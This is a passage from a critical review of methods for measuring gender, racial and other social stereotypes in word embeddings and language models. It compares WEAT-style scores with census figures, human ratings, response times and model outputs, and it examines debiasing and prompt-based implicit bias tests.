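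Meade and colleagues consider Self-Debias the strongest method, since it also worked most consistently for race and religion. It has no SEAT score because it doesn't change the embeddings. A model's outputs can therefore become less stereotyped without changing the result of any concept test on its embeddings.

Some differences are also too small to interpret. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so BERT's improvement from 62.9% to 60.0% after augmentation amounts to a difference of three examples. Meade and colleagues stress that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, like SEAT, can show bias but not its absence.

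Debiasing can also damage the rest of the embedding space. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) reports that removing more principal components from static embeddings steadily distorted the relations between words, but associations with gender remained. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) found a trade-off between keeping words' neighbourhoods stable and preserving analogies. They didn't measure how much bias the debiasing methods removed.

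### An audit of models for hiring

Recruitment software often matches people to jobs by how similar their embeddings are. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audits six embedding models that could be used this way, using 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. The score for each profession is the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies, and Yadav treats a higher score as a sign of less bias.

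A first analysis compared two models by treating every pair of biographies as a separate observation. The largest profession had up to 290 million pairs, and a difference of 0.0046 had a p-value of practically zero. But each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Yadav therefore compared the 28 profession scores, using a test that ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases and decreases balance.

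For the uncertainty within a profession, Yadav resampled the biographies themselves. This is cheap because, for vectors of length 1, the average over all pairs equals the dot product of the two group averages:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i,j} \cos(m_i, f_j) = \bar m \cdot \bar f$$

The clearest comparison is between E5-Base and two fine-tuned versions of it. One learned to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents (binary classification), and the other to imitate a teacher model's scores (distillation).

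| Model | Score | Change from E5-Base (95% interval) | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | – |
| Binary classification | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.002) | 0.22 |
| Distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 (−0.187 to −0.167) | 0.000000007 |

The p-value for distillation is $2/2^{28}$, the lowest possible with 28 professions, because the score fell for every profession. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, but the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the strongest directions. The statistics therefore show that the cosines really fell, but not that gender was the reason.

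A flaw in the score explains how this could happen. If men's and women's biographies had the same average vector, $\bar m \cdot \bar f$ would be the squared length of that average, which depends on how varied the biographies are. A model with no gender difference could therefore score 0.6. Comparing the similarity between men's and women's biographies with the similarity within each group would correct for this.

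Yadav uses StereoSet for further support, measuring cosines between a sentence and its possible completions. The distilled model favoured stereotypes about professions by 0.0129, against 0.0018 for E5-Base. Only the first figure differed significantly from zero, but this doesn't test whether the two models differ from each other. For race, the preference fell from 0.0094 to about zero after distillation. For gender, the binary model had a slightly larger preference than the distilled one (0.0142 against 0.0132), though only the distilled model's was significant. The case against distillation is therefore weak. The audit also didn't measure whether any model ranks candidates unfairly.

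Results from one model are weak evidence about another, even for the same concept. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports WEAT effects of 1.01 to 1.45 for job postings in two embedding models. Its experiments on hiring behaviour used separate chat models, so it treats the WEAT scores as indirect evidence.

### Changes that nobody thought to test

Comparing two models on a preset list of concepts can miss differences in concepts outside it. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to standard tests in general. They study model diffing, which searches for systematic differences between two models without a preset list. One approach has a language model describe how the outputs differ. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into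 many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Kempf and colleagues found that the two approaches performed about equally well, and that the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar comparison problem in diffing, where it is hard to tell which features in a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning itself. One remedy is to train the autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the text separately. A control for extra training would separate the effects in GPT-2 in much the same way.

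The two approaches work well together. If diffing finds that a fine-tuned model treats country names differently, a researcher can write word sets for countries and test that change on sentences not used in the diffing. Concept directions can also track traits other than stereotypes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to find a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, from its definition, and then use that direction to monitor shifts in a model's personality.

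## Agreement with human judgements and social statistics

A concept test can give the same score on every run without measuring a stereotype. To find out what the scores measure, researchers compare them with evidence that doesn't come from embeddings, such as employment figures, people's ratings of words, response times and readers' impressions of a text.

### Jobs and first names

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed a score for single words, which divides a word's WEAT association with female and male words by the standard deviation of its cosines with all of those words. The scores of occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job.

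The GloVe vectors cover only single words, so the researchers shortened job titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they could not reduce to one word. They then repeated the analysis with 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jesse and Taylor. The names' scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 US census.

The names involve little stereotyping. People know that most Kellys are women but have no belief about whether a Kelly should be one. The vectors therefore reflected a fact about the population quite accurately, even though writers rarely state it. They could have come to reflect employment patterns in the same way.

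### A century of text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison to earlier decades. They averaged the vectors of male words into $v_m$ and those of female words into $v_f$, and scored each occupation by how much closer it lay to the female average:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \lVert w - v_m \rVert - \lVert w - v_f \rVert$$

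The employment measure was $\log(p / (1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of women in the job, so an even split gives 0. On Google News vectors, employment in 2015 accounted for 46% of the variance in the scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. This is well below the other study's 0.90, but the two studies used different texts, occupations and scales. Jobs with about as many women as men scored close to zero.

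They then used embeddings trained on American English from each decade of the twentieth century. The scores correlated with census figures in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and the relationship stayed much the same. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women in every decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as their share of these jobs rose.

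The match between the two trends is weaker evidence than the correlations within each decade, because any two quantities that rose over the same forty years would match. A stricter test is whether the occupations that gained women fastest also moved fastest in the embeddings.

Surnames gave a rougher measure of ethnicity. Scores for Hispanic and Asian surnames were significantly related to each group's share of the jobs. However, the occupation closest to white surnames was "smith", itself a common surname, and Garg and colleagues excluded it from the regressions. They also left Black Americans out of the analysis because their method had produced nearly the same surnames for Black and white people, the problem that Antoniak and Mimno later measured.

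### Separating facts from stereotypes

Text that reported employment accurately would also produce these correlations. To test whether the embeddings reflected more than employment facts, Garg and colleagues used Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. Separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variance in the embedding scores and employment explained 41%. In a regression with both, the ratings still predicted the scores (p < 0.00001), but employment no longer did (p > 0.2).

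They also calculated how far each occupation's rating and embedding score differed from what its share of women would predict. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.65, so jobs that people rated as more female than predicted tended to have more female embedding scores than predicted too.

These figures imply that the ratings and employment correlate at about 0.79. The embedding scores correlate at 0.81 with the ratings and 0.64 with employment, and 0.81 × 0.79 is 0.64. The embedding scores therefore correlate with employment about as strongly as they would if they reflected it only through people's beliefs about the jobs.

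This is a good reply to the objection that the scores reflect only facts, but measurement error weakens it. Garg and colleagues matched census categories to single words by hand, while the raters judged the words themselves. The raters also know roughly who does which job, and their knowledge may fit the everyday meaning of a word better than a census category does. The ratings could therefore be the stronger predictor in the regression even if both the ratings and the embedding mostly reflected facts.

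### Gender gaps in countries and states

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared whole societies in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019). They trained a separate word2vec model on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They published the paper at a workshop in August 2019, but the preprint did not appear until January 2026.

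The researchers projected themed sets of words onto a direction from male to female words and compared the averages with statistics on gender gaps. These are some of the strongest relationships. A plus sign means women did better, relative to men, where the words leaned more female.

| Places | Words | Statistic | $R^2$ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---:|:---:|
| Countries | Government | Political empowerment | 0.28 | + |
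| Countries | Workplace | Professional and technical workers | 0.27 | + |
| Countries | Illness | Healthy life expectancy | 0.31 | − |
| US regions | Threat | Pay | 0.51 | − |
| US regions | Crime | State legislators | 0.42 | − |
| US regions | Science and technology | Mathematics and computing degrees | 0.28 | + |

Four sets of random words never exceeded 0.09 on any statistic, which makes it unlikely that just any list of words would have done as well. But four sets are few, and Friedman and colleagues compared many themes with 23 statistics, so some of the highest figures are probably partly due to luck. For each comparison, they also selected the most useful words using a fifth of the places and then calculated $R^2$ on all the places, including that fifth, which inflates the results somewhat.

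The political result probably arises because people tweeting about ministers write "she" more often where more ministers are women. The scores would then track who holds office, without showing what anyone thinks of women in politics. The pay result is harder to explain. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is threatened, but they could probably have explained the opposite result too. States with large and small pay gaps also differ in industry, religion and much else. As the researchers acknowledge, the correlations don't show causes, and English tweets miss most of what people write in many of the countries.

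*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied translated versions of the career, mathematics and science tests to word vectors from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from a large collection of web pages in 75. The stereotypes were stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries, so a high stereotype score doesn't necessarily mean that women in a society have fewer opportunities. A comparison like this also has to account for the amount of text, because languages with little text online have noisier vectors, which lowers the effect size.

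### People's ratings of words

Human ratings are a more direct check on stereotypes than employment data. Garg and colleagues compared their scores for 230 adjectives with ratings, collected in 1977 and 1990, of how strongly people associated each adjective with men or women. The scores from the matching decades agreed significantly with both sets of ratings (p < 0.0002). With this many words, a correlation of about 0.24 is enough for that p-value, so the agreement could be significant without being close.

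Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, tested whether the same stereotypes appear in different kinds of language. They trained embeddings on seven collections with more than 65 million words in total: children's speech to their parents, parents' speech to children, adults' telephone conversations, children's books, adults' books, children's films and television, and adults' films and television. The children talking with their parents were about three years old on average.

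They tested four associations: women with home and men with work, women with the arts and men with science, women with reading and men with mathematics, and women with good and men with bad. Averaged over the seven collections, all four were significant, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 0.76. But fewer than ten of the 28 results for individual collections were significant, and some were in the opposite direction. The averages are good evidence that the stereotypes occur in English generally, but they don't show that each one occurs in every kind of language. The test of musical instruments and weapons worked in all seven collections, so small collections can still give clear results for strong associations.

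Charlesworth and colleagues then scored personality traits and occupations and compared the scores with outside data from roughly the same period as the recorded speech. The intervals for the traits follow from the correlations and the number of words.

| Scores compared with | Words | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children's ratings of traits | 20 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| Adults' classification of traits | 23 | 0.72 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
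| Share of men in each job, 1998 | 82 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

The agreement with adults is fairly strong, but about twenty traits are too few to measure it precisely. The correlation for jobs is much lower than the 0.90 from GloVe. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people may learn job stereotypes from language as well as from seeing who does the jobs, though they recognise that noise could also explain the difference. Noise seems likely to explain a good part of it. In the children's speech, "sheriff" was among the six most female occupations, probably because of a few conversations rather than a belief that three-year-olds share.

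### Words borrowed from the human test

Some agreement between embeddings and psychological tests is to be expected when both use the same words, as in the stereotype tests by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. Psychologists had chosen those words because they thought people would associate them, an expectation they had learned from the same culture that produced the training text. This makes it less surprising that the embedding contained every published bias the researchers tested.

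Copying the psychologists' word lists doesn't guarantee their result, because they chose the words without looking at any vectors. The objection that the lists build in the result matters most for claims that go beyond those words, and the best way to answer it is to use different ones. Charlesworth and colleagues took their traits from a general list of 627 personality words and their occupations from a government list, and the scores still agreed with people's ratings and with employment data. It is also harder to build in a ranking of 82 occupations than a difference between two sets of eight words. However, when Sutton and colleagues replaced the first names in the career test with a much larger set, most of the effect disappeared.

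### Response times in the career test

If embeddings capture the associations behind the IAT, they should reproduce its average results and also predict which associations are strongest and which words people sort fastest.

The evidence across topics is mixed. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Benedek Kurdi and others of 20 social groups, such as Muslims and the unemployed. In both the embeddings and the IAT, groups that scored as warmer also tended to score as more competent. Both results contradict an influential theory that stereotypes of warmth and competence are unrelated or even opposed, although both methods may simply be sensitive to how favourably people regard a group. Across a range of IATs, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) found a correlation of only 0.36 between WEAT scores and the human results. This rose to 0.51 when they added people's ratings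 of how positive or negative the words were.

Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge*, analysed 4,721,084 individual responses from 42,849 people, about 110 each, in the gender and career IAT. Their regression allowed for differences between participants. Measures from language models helped to account for the response times, and older models such as word2vec generally did better than large language models.

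*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, a longer manuscript from the same team (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues), shows how hard such a result is to interpret. It compared 675 model variants with the average response times of 802,070 people in Britain and the United States. The baseline prediction used country and each word's frequency and length. Adding a distance between words from a language model significantly improved this prediction for 48% of the variants. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had the highest correlation, 0.66. However, nine of the ten variants that added most to the baseline prediction were word2vec models, and the best variant was trained on just 200 million words of television subtitles.

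The correlations are given without their sign, which was the opposite of what was expected for the large language models and GloVe. People responded faster when the model placed the words farther apart. Porshnev and colleagues point out that people sort names faster than ordinary nouns, and that large language models represent the two very differently. A model could therefore predict response times well by separating names from nouns, even if it contained no stereotypes. But they also report that the models gave names smaller distances, which should have produced a correlation in the expected direction, so the reversal is still unexplained.

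They checked their results by splitting the participants into two halves, which gave almost identical correlations. This shows that the response times are reliable, but not that the models would predict responses to other words, because both halves sorted the same words. One could test for the stereotype specifically by checking whether the models predict how much slower people become on each word when the pairing of categories goes against the stereotype.

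### A corpus is nobody's mind

All these comparisons are between embeddings and people, but an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text combines the associations of many writers. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors contain no information about how much the writers differed from each other. The same average could come from a population that mildly shares a stereotype or from a minority that writes about it constantly. Published text also overrepresents some people, and Garg and colleagues warn that books from 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes at the time.

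Charlesworth and colleagues reply that they are trying to measure collective representations, not individual minds. The idea comes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim and refers to meanings that belong to a society and appear in its products, such as books and conversations. This answers the objection but limits what the scores can support. An embedding may show that a stereotype is common in a society's language, but researchers still need a survey to find out how many people believe it.

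Researchers who study the media have another reason to be careful about outside statistics. If they want to show that newspapers portray a minority unfairly, they expect the text to differ from reality, so a low correlation with official figures might mean the method works. Instead, they need to know whether readers would find the same associations in the text as the method does.

### What readers notice

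Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, tested this with an experiment. An earlier study had used GloVe to measure whether German news associated ethnic groups with fear or with admiration. Nobody could read all of its nearly 700,000 articles and report an overall impression, so the researchers made small packages of sentences whose associations they could control:

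1. They chose Italians, whom the news had portrayed in a balanced way.
2. They used the embedding to find words associated with admiration, such as "actor", and with fear, such as "escalation".
3. They collected pairs of sentences. One sentence linked Italians to such a word, and the other linked that word to an explicit term for the emotion. For the fear package they had to borrow some sentences about Spaniards and change the nationality.
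4. They removed every other mention of Italians from the news articles, added one package and trained GloVe again, 100 times for each package.
5. They gave 1,937 people 50 sentences each from one package, chosen at random, and asked how the sentences portrayed Italians.

The embedding scores, calculated with the same formula as the occupation scores above, leaned towards admiration for one package and towards fear for another. Scores for a control package with neither association fell between them, though they overlapped with those for the admiration package. The readers' judgements mostly followed the same order. The type of package accounted for 20% of the variance in how positive the portrayal seemed, 21% in perceived admiration and 16% in perceived fear. Eight of the researchers' nine preregistered predictions were confirmed. The exception was the prediction that the admiration sentences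 would make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text and assigned readers at random. With occupations, employment could influence both the vectors and people's beliefs, so the two might agree even if nobody noticed a stereotype in the text. Here, the facts about Italians were the same for everyone, and readers' existing opinions of Italians should have averaged out between the groups, so the sentences must have caused the differences in judgement. The same packages of sentences had also moved the embedding scores.

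It is less certain that readers picked up the indirect association. The fear package contained many sentences with explicit words for fear, while the control package had none. Readers may have responded to the fear package's overall gloomy tone, or to sentences that directly portrayed Italians badly. A better control would keep the frightening sentences but pair them with sentences about Italians that share no words with them. If readers still found Italians more frightening, tone would be the likely reason.

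Müller and colleagues also note that they tested only one group, one static method and three levels of association, so the experiment doesn't show how large a difference in scores has to be before readers notice it. Most of the readers were highly educated, and they read the sentences together, whereas newspaper readers would come across them over months. The questions were about how the text portrayed Italians, so the results don't show whether the readers' own attitudes changed.

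## Agreement with what models do

Agreement with readers or with employment figures doesn't show that the stereotypes in a model's embeddings affect what it does. To find out whether they do, researchers compare intrinsic measures of the embeddings with extrinsic measures of a system's outputs or decisions. If the two agreed closely, a developer could run a quick word test instead of testing every application separately.

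### Static embeddings in two applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made this comparison across hundreds of trained models. Each experiment went as follows:

1. Train static embeddings on Wikipedia or on tweets, using either word2vec or fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.
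2. Make the vectors more or less stereotyped, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart.
3. Compute WEAT's effect size.
4. Train an application on top of the fixed vectors and measure how much better it works for one group than for another.
5. Repeat with vectors of varying bias and correlate the two measures.

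One application was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes may link "she" to the nurse. The extrinsic measure was the gap in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and the measure was the gap in performance between tweets aimed at different groups.

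For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap when the vectors came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. When the gap was measured in the share of hateful tweets that the system caught, the correlation was positive if the researchers had moved the vectors and negative if they had removed text. The Spanish experiments, on hate speech against women and against migrants, showed no overall trend either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

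### Testing for the wrong concept

The hate speech results are less surprising given that the English WEAT tests measured how gender was linked with careers, mathematics and science. There is no obvious reason why a system that associates men with science should miss abuse aimed at women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word sets taken from the application tests. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference but still little or none for hate speech, so mismatched words can't be the whole explanation. A developer who relied on WEAT alone would also have missed a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), which remained even when the vectors had a WEAT score of 0.

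In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured bias as the variance in each model's scores across groups defined by gender, race or religion. The 12 correlations between CEAT, the test that samples real sentences, and extrinsic measures ranged from −0.42 to 0.67 and averaged only 0.10.

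CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words here, but three of the four extrinsic measures concerned toxic language. The researchers therefore picked 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words by hand from a collection of online comments and ran CEAT again:

| Extrinsic measure | Words in CEAT | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting toxic comments | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
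| | Toxic / non-toxic | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Detecting hate speech | Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| | Toxic / non-toxic | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity of text the model writes | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| | Toxic / non-toxic | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose and one stayed the same, raising the average from 0.11 to 0.39. The fourth extrinsic measure was how positive or negative the text the models generated was. Its correlation with CEAT fell for gender and race when the toxic words replaced the unpleasant ones, as expected if the match between concepts matters. Most of the correlations were still not significant.

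The variance between groups doesn't show which groups are disfavoured most, so a model whose embeddings disfavour women and whose outputs disfavour men would still count as a case of agreement.

### Unreliable scores on both sides

Weak correlations can also come from noise. If two tests each correlate at only 0.5 with themselves when repeated, they will correlate at about 0.5 with each other even if they measure the same thing. Many scores for contextual models are probably no more reliable than that, since the choice of template alone can change them considerably.

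Extrinsic measures have the same weakness. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts, raising the randomness setting from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. In the study of static embeddings, the hate speech systems differed even with unaltered vectors. Precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. A developer who compared only the outputs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training text.

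The correlations are uncertain because the samples are small. Only 12 of the 19 contextual models could write text suitable for the generation tests, and a sample of 12 is usually too small to detect a true correlation of 0.5. Several of the models were also different sizes of the same design, so there were fewer than 12 independent cases.

Delobelle and colleagues tested only five models, all relatives of BERT. They fine-tuned each one to predict people's professions from short biographies and measured how much its accuracy differed between men and women. A version of WEAT that uses the word's own vector in a template correlated strongly with this gap, while some other measures correlated much less. But with five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant, so the study can't establish which measures work. Most of the correlations were also negative, which is puzzling. The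 researchers call this expected because the gap grows with bias, but a standard WEAT score grows with bias too, so its correlation with the gap should be positive.

They advise researchers to avoid measures based on embeddings and to test applications directly. In their conclusion, they soften this slightly and suggest using the WEAT version that had correlated well, alongside application tests and measures based on the model's word probabilities. The advice to test applications is sound even if the correlations are too uncertain to support it, because people are affected by how a model is applied, for example when it is used to choose who gets a job interview.

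### Information that the classifier does not use

Embeddings can also contain a stereotype that the rest of the system ignores. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied this by debiasing the application and then looking at the embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict professions from biographies. Some versions learned from the original biographies, and others from sets that the researchers had changed in one of three ways:

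- Oversampling repeats biographies until each profession has as many women as men.
- Subsampling leaves biographies out until the numbers are equal.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

To measure gender information in the vectors, they trained a probe and calculated how much it would compress a list of the people's genders:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{\text{bits needed to record the genders without the vectors}}{\text{bits needed with the probe's predictions}}$$

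A list of 1,000 binary labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe predicts the labels well enough to reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help. The calculation tests the probe repeatedly as it learns from more examples, so a probe that needs many examples gets a lower score.

The last two columns of the table measure stereotyping in the predictions. They give the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in a profession and the difference in how often the system recognises women and men who work in it. The final column shows the correlation after the researchers froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained a new classifier on top of it with the original biographies.

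| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Stereotyping | Stereotyping with a new classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced stereotyping from 0.76 to 0.32, but most of the stereotyping returned with the new classifier. The vectors had kept the gender information, and the first classifier had learned not to use it. In another experiment, the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the classifier on subsampled biographies, which reduced stereotyping to 0.15. No score computed from RoBERTa's vectors could have predicted this improvement, because the vectors had not changed.

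Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a way to detect such superficial debiasing. Compression distinguished the models better than CEAT did, but it's a doubtful measure of bias. The scrubbed model had less than half the compression of the subsampled one, yet the two showed almost the same stereotyping with new classifiers. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the model trained on the original biographies. Biographies contain words like "she", so a probe can probably find gender in almost any representation of them, whether or not the model links gender to professions.

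For coreference, the probe's task was closer to a stereotype test, predicting whether a profession is stereotypically male or female from its vector in sentences with the pronouns hidden. Compression explained 82% of the variance in the models' accuracy gap, compared with 25% for CEAT. However, the models fall into two clusters, and almost any measure that separates them will correlate strongly with the gap. Models trained with extra copies of the text with the genders swapped had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points.

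The link also depends on the text used for the probe. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison for the profession task, but measured compression on the coreference sentences instead of the biographies. The correlation with stereotyping disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025). A developer would therefore need labelled text from the application itself, and could use that text to test the application directly instead.

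### Debiasing that carries over

Changes inside a model can still affect its behaviour. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) debiased RoBERTa while training it for one task, discarded the classifier, and then fine-tuned the rest for another task without further debiasing. For hate speech, they measured how far the false-alarm rate for sentences mentioning each of 25 groups, such as Muslims, departs from the overall rate. For coreference, they measured the same kind of gap as in the studies above. Lower numbers are better in every column.

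| First task → second task | Second task only | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech on Stormfront → hate speech on Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Gab → hate speech on Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Professions from biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Debiasing the first task helped in all three rows, but most of the improvement for hate speech came from the additional training on a similar task. Debiasing lowered the score only from 14.0 to 12.2, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (3.3). Its effect was clearer when both tasks used posts from Gab, where the score fell from 21.5 to 17.7 with the additional training and to 10.0 with debiasing. In the coreference row, the first task did more harm than debiasing could undo. Debiasing the second task directly worked much better for hate speech,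 with scores of about 4 on both sites.

Jin and colleagues didn't test the embeddings for any concept, so their results show that debiasing can persist through fine-tuning, but not that a word test would have detected it. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) gives more direct evidence. It changed the gender bias in the input embeddings of a small language model of an older type, and the bias in a later task changed as well. Embeddings can therefore influence a model's behavior even when scores taken on them predict that behavior poorly.

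A score may also be more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models. Jeliński and colleagues measured sentence-based shifts against anchors, and these shifts tracked the outputs of fine-tuned chat models fairly well. The coreference result for RoBERTa also came from versions of a single model. Cao and colleagues compared models that differed in size, training text and design, any of which could change an embedding score without changing how the model treats people.

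### Putting the word sets to the model as a question

Many companies don't let outsiders see the internal vectors of their chat models, and a 2025 survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), describes a growing shift towards measuring word associations with prompts. The best-known test of this kind comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The prompt lists words from two attribute sets in random order, such as seven about weddings and seven about offices, and tells the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If $a$ and $b$ are the names, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words that stereotypes link to them, and $N$ counts how many words from a set the model gives to a name, the score is

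$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score for that reply is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

The formula doesn't quite match the researchers' example, in which Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words. They report a score of 0.29, which comes from dividing by the seven words in each set. The formula divides by the number of words each name received, 4 for Julia and 10 for Ben, and gives 0.35. The two versions agree only if both names get the same number of words or the score is 0, so comparing scores between studies requires knowing which version each one used.

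The researchers ran the test on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had done well on ordinary bias tests. For example, when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 recognised this 98% of the time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found a similar contrast in seven later models. They showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones.

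These scores are hard to interpret because the model has to choose. The prompt gives it no reason to put "wedding" with Julia or with Ben, so a weak association could decide every word and produce a score of 1. WEAT's effect size is also insensitive to the strength of an association. Some words also have other meanings that could affect the scores. GPT-4 gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative ones to "black", but "black" means something bad in many English phrases that don't refer to people. The bias was smaller when the test used names of African origin.

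#### Whether the answers predict decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Most models made stereotyped choices more often than chance. Larger models tended to score higher on the word test but were not more biased in their decisions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more biased decisions.

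Within GPT-4, raising the word test score by 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The word test also predicted decisions better than an embedding score did. The two scores correlated at 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for averages by category. The study's design weakens both findings. GPT-4 did the word test and then the decision in a single prompt, so if it had just written "Julia" after "wedding", it may have given her the wedding workshop to stay consistent. GPT-4's own vectors were not available, so the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4's own embeddings would have predicted its decisions.

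GPT-4's answers also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, it recommended science to female students 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. This is a much milder preference than its answers suggested when it had to divide the two subjects between a woman and a man.

#### What reasoning changes

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word association test to four families of models with and without this reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each:

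| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Scores fell by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude but barely changed for Gemini and Llama. The reduction is clearer for Claude because the researchers only switched a setting on or off, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in other ways. For Llama, they could only add an instruction to think step by step.

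To see whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before words such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. Most likely, some models recognise social stereotypes when they reason and avoid them because developers trained them to. The differences between stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning most reduced the link between race and guilt, which is widely known to be harmful, and least reduced associations with words such as "dark" and "light", which often have nothing to do with people.

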